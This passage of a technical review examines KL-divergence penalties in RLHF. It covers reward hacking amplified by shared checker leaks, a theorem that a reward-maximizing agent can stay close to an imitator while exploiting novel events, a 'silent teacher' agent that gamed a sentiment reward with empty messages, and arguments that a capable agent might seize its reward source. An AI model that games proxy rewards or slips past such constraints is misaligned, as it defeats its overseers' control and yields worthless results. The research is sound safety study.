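They varied how many prompts shared the same leak, from one to all 64, while the checker's error rate stayed fixed. They then trained each policy for 400 steps without a KL penalty, with ten random seeds per condition. At the step size that their selection rule favoured, the hack fraction fell to 2.5% when every prompt had its own leak and ended at 16.0% when all prompts shared one. Final accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%. The second result varied a lot, with final hack fractions from 2% to 56% and a median below the starting value. Larger steps and other training algorithms gave a clearer increase:

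| Training algorithm and step size | Change in hack fraction, separate leaks | Change in hack fraction, one shared leak |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.001 | −10.2 points | +2.8 points |
| Adam, 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO with sampled answers, 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| Plain gradient steps, 0.3 | −7.7 | +86.7 |

This happens because all prompts share one set of weights. When a wrong answer is accepted on one prompt, training makes that answer more likely on other prompts too, and training on each prompt where it is rejected makes it less likely again. If a leak works on every prompt, no training reverses the increase. To check this, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network. The hack fraction then changed by only 0.2 points for each doubling of the number of prompts that shared a leak, compared with 2.1 points for the shared network.

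Adding a KL penalty pulled the policy back to the reference's proportions, as the theory predicts. With separate leaks, this did harm. At a beta of 0.3, the hack fraction no longer fell, and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the reference's mix of honest and exploitative answers is better than the mix training would reach without it.

The results also help show which flaws to repair. In a further experiment, the checker accepted two wrong answers for every prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to that prompt. Li and colleagues compared removing the shared leak with removing all the separate ones. Each repair eliminates 64 errors, but removing the shared leak left accuracy higher than removing the separate ones did, by 8 points at the smaller step size and 38 points at the larger one. The checker's own score was at least 97.3% in all these runs and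 did not reflect the difference.

Li and colleagues planted these leaks, and a shared error here is the same two-digit string, whereas a language model's exploits would be whole strategies that vary from task to task. They suggest that this mechanism may explain why earlier studies of language models disagree about whether training amplifies exploits, but they have not tested it on those models.

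## Can the reference policy be trusted as an anchor?

A KL budget only limits how far a policy moves from its reference, so its protection depends on what the reference is. The reference can stand for three different things, and closeness to each one guarantees something different:

| The reference is | What a small KL from it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted demonstrator, such as a careful human expert | How often the tuned policy does things the demonstrator almost never does | The demonstrator's own mistakes carry over |
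| A model trained to imitate the demonstrator | How often the tuned policy does things the model almost never does | The model may do things the demonstrator never would |
| The source of the replies that raters compared | How far the reward model's average error can rise above its level on those replies, if the error has light tails | Those replies may themselves be harmful |

Nobody can compute a policy's KL from a human demonstrator, because nobody knows how likely a person is to write each possible reply. RLHF therefore uses a trained model as the reference. In the usual setup, which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) describes, raters compare pairs of replies sampled from that same model. The reference then both imitates the demonstrator and supplies the replies used to train the reward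 model. If the compared replies came from other models, a small KL from the reference would not show that the policy's replies resemble the reward model's training data.

### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

Suppose a human assistant never deletes a user's files, and a model trained on the assistant's work does so once in 1,000 tasks. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, KL(assistant || model), which is only 0.001 nats. A tuned policy identical to the model has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the assistant, because it sometimes does something the assistant never does. With a budget of 1 nat of KL from the model, tuning could raise the rate of deletion to 22%.

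Cohen and colleagues begin with a two-outcome example of this kind. It works because KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour through a third point. The order of the arguments matters too. Pretraining reduces KL(demonstrator || model), which hardly penalizes a model for putting a little probability on actions the demonstrator never takes. The RLHF budget limits KL(policy || model), which leaves room for the policy to take those actions more often.

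### A simple policy in a new situation

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealized imitator, more training data closes this gap extremely slowly. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture of every computable model in which a model with an L-bit program gets a prior weight of 2^(−L). No computer can run it, but it represents a learner that reasons carefully and never rules anything out too early. The theorem also uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x.

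Trusted people take the first actions, and the imitator learns from them. An agent then takes over and tries to maximize a utility function U, which plays the role of the proxy reward, within a KL budget measured from the imitator. An event E is any condition on the history so far that a program can check, such as "the ten-thousandth message has arrived". Suppose E happens for the first time. For any target v below the highest achievable utility, some policy exceeds v with

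KL(policy || imitator) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v × h) + d bits.

Here h is the probability the mixture gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search procedure and Bayes' rule. The term K(v × h) appears because the search needs a stopping point. One can choose v so that v × h is easy to describe, perhaps by aiming slightly below the optimum. The KL covers everything the agent does after that history, until the end of its life.

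The proof has four steps. B stands for the right-hand side of the bound.

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator's actions, and add an instruction to search for a policy with utility above v and follow it once E has happened. The new program is at most B bits longer.
2. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−B) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
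4. When E first happens, the programs with the added instruction still hold at least 2^(−B) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−B) times the probability that the utility-seeking policy gives it. The log of the density ratio never exceeds B bits, so its average can't either.

The bound doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrator is or how long the imitator observed it. With more data, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred becomes harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent can also use no KL until a suitable event occurs, by behaving exactly like the imitator, and then have its whole budget available.

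How much this matters depends on the size of the budget. Suppose B is 1,000 bits (693 nats), the length of a 125-byte program. A budget of 10 nats per conversation is far below that, so the theorem doesn't show that a near-optimal policy would fit within it. But an agent with a budget of 0.05 nats per token would accumulate 693 nats in about 14,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore most worrying for long-running agents with a per-step limit.

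The result also shows only that a policy can reach high utility with little KL divergence from the reference policy. It doesn't show that high utility is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a very capable agent would secure its reward by taking control of the process that supplies it. They acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic learning algorithm, but argue that a failure of ideal reasoning is a reason to worry about models that come closer to it. A real neural network doesn't keep a separate weight for every program, so the probability it gives to a particular strategy could be far above or far below 2^(−B).

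Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, does worse than limiting KL. Under this limit, only actions that are optimal for the flawed utility become more likely than under the reference. This holds even if the reference is the demonstrator itself.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves similarly by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token transcript.

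A constant penalty per token didn't work well in their attempts. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty had little effect, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevented learning. So they built a policy network with a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use and mixes its own distribution with the reference's to match. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

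With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. Each empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and shorter turns let more of them fit in an episode. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in extra turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't force complete silence, but it used almost all of its budget moving in that direction, with moderate success. When the researchers doubled the episode length without changing the total budget, empty replies stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20.

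GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Teacher judged better | Teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the reference | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against the reference | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the reference policy produces it at least once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the agents are more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. Their inference is plausible, but it rests on a guess about the training data, and the agents with a 10-nat budget were silent only some of the time. If enough real transcripts contain empty turns,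 a perfect imitator would have allowed the same exploit.

The experiment doesn't test the link between high utility and simplicity. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from being the best way to earn this reward.

### What a reference does protect against

A reference policy protects against outputs that it almost never produces. An output with zero probability under the reference stays impossible under any finite KL budget, and the minimum KL divergence needed to make a behaviour certain, log(1/p), rises as the reference's probability p of that behaviour falls. Developers can lower p for unwanted behaviours before reinforcement learning starts by filtering the training text or fine-tuning on good examples.

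Making a behaviour rarer in the reference policy helps more under a penalty than under a budget. At the optimum for a fixed beta, cutting the behaviour's reference odds a hundredfold also cuts its tuned odds a hundredfold. Suppose a behaviour scores 1 point more than everything else and beta is 0.2. If its reference probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, its tuned probability falls from 60% to 1.5%. Under a budget of 1 nat, the same change lowers its maximum tuned probability only from 36% to 16%.

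This protection applies in situations where p really is low. Fine-tuning on good examples shows a model how to act on similar prompts, but in the theorem, the dangerous programs agree with every example and differ only after something new happens.

The KL penalty for departing from a reference policy can also be large for odd wording but small for bad plans. In *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suspects, without having measured it, that the KL term works mostly at the level of sentences, so it prevents gibberish but a model could still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. The KL of a whole text does include its plan, but the total can stay small if the reference assigns high probability to each step given the ones before it.

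### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. With two equally plausible models of the human assistant, the result might be:

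| Action | Model A | Model B | Ordinary Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Delete the files | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.20 |

From the ordinary imitator, a policy could make deletion certain for 3 nats. From the pessimistic one, no finite budget is enough.

The general guarantee follows in one step. If the demonstrator's true policy is among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Every density ratio measured from the imitator is then at least as large as the one measured from the demonstrator, so

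KL(policy || pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy || demonstrator).

A budget on the left side therefore also limits the right side, which nobody could compute directly. To keep the true policy in the set, the imitator retains each model whose weight is at least alpha times the combined weight of all models at least as likely as that one. If alpha is less than delta times the true policy's prior weight, the true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − delta.

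Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a small simulated problem. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of requests. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the probability of asking tends to zero over time.

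No one knows how to do this efficiently for a large language model. The method needs posterior weights for a vast collection of models, and the guarantee fails if the true policy isn't among them. It also needs a person available to answer its queries. An ensemble of trained networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

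Other researchers let an agent ask for help without using a KL penalty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a guarantee of high reward for an agent with a mentor in environments where some mistakes are permanent. An earlier method, by Kosoy, requires a Bayesian posterior, "which is intractable without strong assumptions", according to the paper.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give the agent a reason to avoid anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an unfamiliar scheme and would risk that loss by trying it. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random, with a probability that shrinks from one in 10 at step 1,000 to one in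 100 at step one million. The mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its own reward-seeking policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so. This addresses the simple new events that the KL budget handles badly, but the agent again relies on an idealized Bayesian learner.

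Any anchor to human behaviour also limits what a system can achieve. On LessWrong, readers of Cohen and colleagues objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't do. One argued that people can judge results even when they couldn't imitate the methods, and might reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps toward it. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this, and describe their aim as performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

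### Several references at once

A simpler way to rule out more behaviour is to penalize divergence from several models. With weights alpha_i that add up to 1, the objective is

E_policy[proxy reward] − beta × sum over i of alpha_i × KL(policy || reference_i).

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that a weighted sum of KL penalties toward several references is equivalent to a single KL penalty toward their weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose two equally weighted references give an output probabilities of one in 100 and one in a million. Their geometric mean is one in 10,000 before rescaling, while their ordinary average is about one in 200. If either reference gives the output zero probability, the combined reference does too. Swapping the arguments of each KL replaces the geometric mean with the ordinary average, which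 gives nonzero probability to any output that at least one reference can produce.

The geometric mean is a milder version of the pessimistic imitator's minimum, and it doesn't require a posterior. It helps only where the models disagree, and models trained on similar text may all assign some probability to the same bad behaviour.

The paper also bounds the loss from learning the reward using n comparisons of replies drawn from the combined reference. The bound shrinks like 1/n, but it assumes that no policy within the KL budget has a density ratio above some constant C, which a KL budget alone doesn't ensure. The constants are also large. With rewards between 0 and 1, a beta of 1, 100 candidate reward models and 95% confidence, the bound falls below 1 only after more than 53,000 comparisons, even if C is 1.

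### Bias inherited from the reference

A reference that makes some outputs rare also holds back outputs that people want. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this happens even when the reward model has no error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF developers commonly use to fit reward models, exp(reward difference) is the odds that a rater prefers one reply to another. With a beta of 1, the tilted distribution therefore gives

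tuned odds = reference odds × raters' odds.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a suggestion of tea to one of coffee, and the reference policy suggests tea 10% of the time. The tuned policy then suggests tea only 14% of the time. A smaller beta doesn't solve the problem in general. At a beta of 0.1, the tuned policy suggests tea 86% of the time, which overshoots the raters' 60%. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority preference practically disappears. They prove that replacing KL with any other f-divergence, such as chi-squared, doesn't remove the bias.

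They then sampled pairs of replies from versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect length is the reason, because a text's probability shrinks with every added token. If so, the imbalance is weaker evidence of the reference's opinions than it seems. A model that often recommends tea may still give any one long recommendation a low probability, partly because there are so many ways to write it.

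One remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so each reply's probability is proportional to exp(reward). To avoid encouraging nonsense, it applies the bonus only to replies that are likely enough under the reference policy, and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. With a beta of 1, the average KL between the tuned model's pairwise preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But matching preferences over texts doesn't match preferences over opinions. If 1,000 acceptable texts recommend tea and 10 recommend coffee, all with the same reward, the corrected policy recommends tea 99% of the time.

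### Moving the reference

Some developers weaken the constraint from the original reference by periodically replacing it with the current policy. If each stage of training reaches its optimum, the policy after k stages is the original reference reweighted by exp(k × proxy reward / beta). A fixed reference with a penalty of beta / k would give the same policy. For the chatbot with two replies, two stages at a beta of 0.455 raise the odds of flattery to 81 to one. The KL from the reset reference is then only 0.07 nats, while the KL from the original reference is 0.63 nats.

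By this argument, resets should do nothing that a smaller beta couldn't. Ackermann and colleagues found that they do. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the true reward. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they compared a beta of 0.3 with resets every 200 steps to a beta of 0.06 without resets. After 1,200 steps, when the theory predicts a match, the proxy rewards were indeed similar, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. The table shows how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset, according to the larger reward model:

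| Model | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Lowering beta in steps while keeping the original reference worked better than holding beta constant, but not as well as resetting the reference. The formula describes only the optimum of each stage, and two training runs can approach that optimum through different policies.

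Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness. An exploit often sits on a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where a tiny change in the reply changes the score a lot. If the true reward varies smoothly, such a peak must be partly due to error in the proxy. Late in each stage, the gradient of the average reward shrank, the policy became less sensitive to small changes in its weights, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's replies. The next stage started from a region where the proxy was more reliable. Their proof assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe text.

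They also tried penalizing the size of the gradient directly, without any KL penalty. The next table gives win rates for Qwen2.5 models on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
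| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets had no clear advantage over a fixed reference here, so their success in summarization may not carry over to other tasks. The gradient penalty did best at every size, and also when a language model graded answers to school mathematics problems. In that test, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy started with 37.5% of its answers correct. It ended with 1.9% correct without any penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

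A gradient penalty does not limit the KL from the original model, so guarantees based on a KL budget do not apply to it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could also lead a policy toward flat errors, which stay the same when the wording of a reply changes slightly. For example, a reward model might give every flattering reply the same bonus.

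## Do the KL values reported in fine-tuning measure the real divergence?

The KL values reported in fine-tuning often don't measure the real divergence. They are estimates from a limited number of replies, and sometimes they estimate a different quantity from the one a budget is meant to limit. Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. Developers therefore sample replies, compute each reply's probability under the policy and the reference, and average some function of the two.

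### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three such functions. For a reply drawn from the policy, let r be its reference probability divided by its policy probability. Then

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

k1 is the log density ratio from the definition, so its average is exactly the KL. k3 adds r − 1, which averages zero under the policy and therefore leaves the average unchanged. k2 is an approximation that works when the two distributions are close. For the chatbot that flatters nine times in ten, with a reference of even odds, the true KL is 0.368 nats:

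| Estimator | Value for a flattering reply | Value for a candid reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k1 can be negative for a single reply, and even for a small batch, although the true KL never is. k2 and k3 can't be negative. k3 is also much less noisy when the policy has barely moved. Schulman took two normal distributions whose means were 0.1 standard deviations apart, where the KL is 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of one k1 value was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k3. With means one standard deviation apart, the figures were 2 and 1.7, and k2 was 25% too high. For the chatbot, k3 is slightly noisier than k1.

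### The right value with the wrong gradient

Training needs more than the value of the KL. It needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's weights. Changing the policy affects the average of an estimator in two ways, because it changes how often each reply occurs and also changes the estimator's value for each reply. Developers can put the estimator in one of two places, and each accounts for only one of these effects:

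- In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number subtracted from a reply's score. Training then makes replies with large estimates less common, but ignores how the estimates themselves change.
- In the loss, the software differentiates the estimator's formula for the sampled replies. This captures how the estimates change, but ignores the change in how often each reply occurs.

For the chatbot, the true KL rises at a rate of log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20 nats per unit of probability, as flattery becomes more common. A correct penalty pushes back at this rate. The actual rates are:

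| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.20 | 0 |
| k2 | −1.12 | 2.20 |
| k3 | −2.25 | 4.44 |

Of the single placements, only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are correct. Putting k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average. Putting k3 in the reward gives the wrong sign. The candid reply has become rare, so its k3 value is large, and penalizing it makes the chatbot flatter users even more. Adding the two entries for k3 gives 2.20, so putting k3 in both places would also be correct.

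The 4.44 is the rate of change of KL(reference || policy), the KL with its arguments reversed. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove that k3 in the loss always has the expected gradient of this reversed KL when one draws a single output from the policy. The restraint on the policy comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the estimator's average correct but multiplies the strength of the penalty by the same constant.

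The reversed penalty offers far less protection against rare behaviours. According to Tang and Munos, its optimum gives each output a probability of

beta × reference probability / (lambda − reward),

where lambda is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference shows a behaviour once in a million replies, the behaviour scores 0.5 more than anything else, and beta is 0.1. Under the ordinary KL penalty, its optimal probability is 0.015%. Under the reversed penalty it is 80%. The reversed KL of that policy is only 1.6 nats, while KL(policy || reference) is 10.6. A training run would still have to sample the behaviour before it could reinforce it.

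Many implementations compute a KL penalty for each token and differentiate these penalties separately, which ignores the effect of a token on later ones. Suppose a reply can open with A or B, and the policy and the reference both give each a probability of one half. Their distributions over the rest of the reply are identical after A but diverge by 5 nats after B. The policy's KL over whole replies could be lowered by making B less likely. A token-level loss doesn't encourage this, because both models give the first token the same probabilities. Putting k1 in the reward avoids this problem if each token's penalty includes the log ratios of the tokens that follow. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) likewise adds a term for the influence of earlier tokens on later text.

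These mistakes are common. GRPO puts k3 in the loss, and Tang and Munos find similar designs in widely used open training software, including TRL and Open Instruct. Such a penalty can still restrain a policy, but the usual formula for the optimum no longer predicts where training will end up.

### What the wrong gradient does in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with an automatic checker, using betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1:

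| Estimator and position | Correct gradient on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No | Unstable in several runs, including Llama at every beta except 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable, but less accurate than k1 in the reward |

They compared the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. At a beta of 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were on average 6.21% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests, and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it hadn't trained on. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% and 3.65%. In a separate test at a beta of 0.1, putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss also beat putting k3 in the loss alone.

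The experiments favour a correct penalty over an incorrect one, but they aren't evidence that a penalty improves accuracy. A larger beta lowered scores, and in another test, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best. Shah and colleagues could not explain the gap between the two stable combinations from the models' entropy or their reversed KL. They also used a checker that compares answers with known solutions, so the results provide little evidence about how much proxy error each penalty allows.

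The direction of the KL matters less when a policy stays close to its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with a beta of 0.001, and found that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at a given KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, using the KL alone. The two models started far apart, and the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss did little to reduce it. Gradients that took later tokens into account reduced it faster than the token-level gradient.

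k3 can also fail because r is an exponential of the log ratio. If a text is 20 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, r is about 485 million, while k2 is only 200. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, ran into this with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in several passes instead of writing from left to right. These models don't supply the usual token-by-token probabilities, so the researchers applied the estimators to an approximate log-probability of the whole text. On Sudoku puzzles, rewards stayed low with k3 and collapsed to zero with k1, while k2 gave stable learning.

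### Samples from an older policy

All three estimators assume that the replies come from the policy being measured. But developers often generate a large batch of replies and update the policy several times before generating more. Suppose the chatbot now flatters 90% of the time, but the replies come from an earlier version that flattered 80% of the time. Then k1 averages 0.15 and k3 averages 0.59, while the true KL is 0.37. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 on such samples no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

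As with logged rewards, the bias can be corrected by weighting each value by the reply's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. For the chatbot, both estimators then give 0.37 again. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open language model, describes adding it. The weight also corrects the token-level gradient. It depends on the current policy, so differentiating it supplies the part of the gradient that is missing when k3 is used in the loss without it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this works even with fresh samples, where the weight equals 1 but its gradient is not zero.

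For long texts, the correction is usually incomplete. The exact weight multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens, so if each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and a few replies would dominate the average. Developers therefore tend to weight each token separately, which corrects the probabilities of the next token but not how often the policy reaches the text before it. Shah and colleagues note that none of their four combinations has a correct whole-text gradient on stale samples. But when they trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with increasingly old samples, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable, while training without a penalty was unstable.

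### Rare replies that the samples miss

A correct formula can still give a misleading figure if the samples don't include the replies that matter. Suppose a policy shows some behaviour in 1% of its replies, and those replies have a log ratio of 10, so they are about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference. The behaviour contributes 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 nats to the KL. A batch of 64 replies has a 53% chance of containing no instance of it:

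0.99^64 = 0.53.

If the policy otherwise matches the reference, the true KL is 0.09 nats. A batch without the behaviour gives an estimate of −0.01 with k1 and 0.00005 with k3. One instance of the behaviour in the batch raises both estimates to about 0.15. Most batches would therefore show almost no change in the policy, and the rest would overstate the change.

Averaging over many batches helps if the policy changes slowly. A developer needs 299 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of replies, and about 30,000 if it occurs in one reply in 10,000. A behaviour that depends on a rare phrase won't appear if none of the prompts contain that phrase, however many replies the developer samples.

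Statistical error bars don't account for behaviours missing from the sample, because they are calculated from the variation among the sampled replies. If 64 replies contain no instance of a behaviour, its rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. With a log ratio of 100, that behaviour would add 4.6 nats to the KL, which the estimate would miss. With 10,000 replies, the same calculation gives 0.03 nats. A developer can turn a sample into an upper limit on the KL only by also assuming a limit on the log ratio.

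### Exact sums at each token

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but k1 uses only the probability of the token that was sampled. Amini and colleagues instead calculate the exact KL between the two full next-token distributions at each position in a sampled reply, then add these values up over the reply. Statisticians call this step Rao-Blackwellization. By the chain rule for KL, the estimate is still correct on average, and it is never noisier than k1. It also can't be negative. The extra sums don't change how the total amount of computation grows, because the models already produce the full distributions.

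They tested this on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and 4,000 replies to each, and compared the estimators when each estimate used only a few replies per prompt:

| Estimator | One reply per prompt | Ten replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

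The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations. With one reply per prompt, the new estimator cuts the variance by about half, so it needs roughly half as many replies for the same precision.

k3 was by far the noisiest, although its usual attraction is low noise. The cause was negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the tuned model almost never did. Their r is enormous on the rare occasions when they turn up. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability. Missing samples can have the same effect. If the reference writes a certain reply 30% of the time and the policy writes it once in a million, a sample of 4,000 will almost certainly not include it, and the k3 average will be about 0.3 nats too low.

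Amini and colleagues also used the estimator's gradient in training. Over five runs, rewards and KL values varied much less than with the k1-based gradient. They then trained 18 models with each method at different betas. The new method produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats.

The estimator helps with some rare behaviours. If the behaviour that occurs 1% of the time always begins with an unusual first word, the exact sum at the first token includes it, and every sampled reply gives the correct 0.09 nats. But if the policy and the reference both write a certain opening 1% of the time, and only the policy follows it with the behaviour, the sums include the behaviour only when a sampled reply starts with that opening. In 53% of batches of 64, no reply does.

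Some developers save memory by storing probabilities for only the K most likely tokens and merging the others into one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that the resulting KL is too low by exactly the divergence within the merged group. If the merged tokens have a total probability of 2% under both models, they add nothing to the reported KL, even if the policy has moved half of that probability to a token that is very unlikely under the reference.

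### Why logged figures are hard to compare

Even without sampling error, different conventions give the same chatbot very different figures:

| Calculation | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| Policy against the original reference | 0.37 |
| Arguments reversed | 0.51 |
| Negative log ratios set to zero | 0.53 |
| Replies sampled at a temperature of 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Reference reset when the policy flattered 80% of the time | 0.04 |

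Temperature controls how random sampling is. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two replies, so odds of nine to one become 81 to one. A KL measured at temperature 1 therefore doesn't describe a chatbot that runs at 0.5. Discarding unlikely tokens during sampling also changes the distribution. Clipping large log ratios, as in the generalization bound of Tang, Chen and He, lowers the measured KL by understating the most extreme departures, which is the opposite of the effect of removing negative log ratios.

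Per-token KL values also depend on how they are averaged. GRPO divides each reply's total by its length before averaging over replies. Suppose one reply has 100 tokens, another has 1,000, and each has a total log ratio of 10 nats. GRPO's average is 0.055 nats per token, while dividing all 20 nats by all 1,100 tokens gives 0.018. Multiplying the second figure by the mean length of 550 tokens gives the correct 10 nats per reply, but multiplying the first gives 30. A per-token value can't be reliably converted to a per-reply value unless the developer states how it was averaged.

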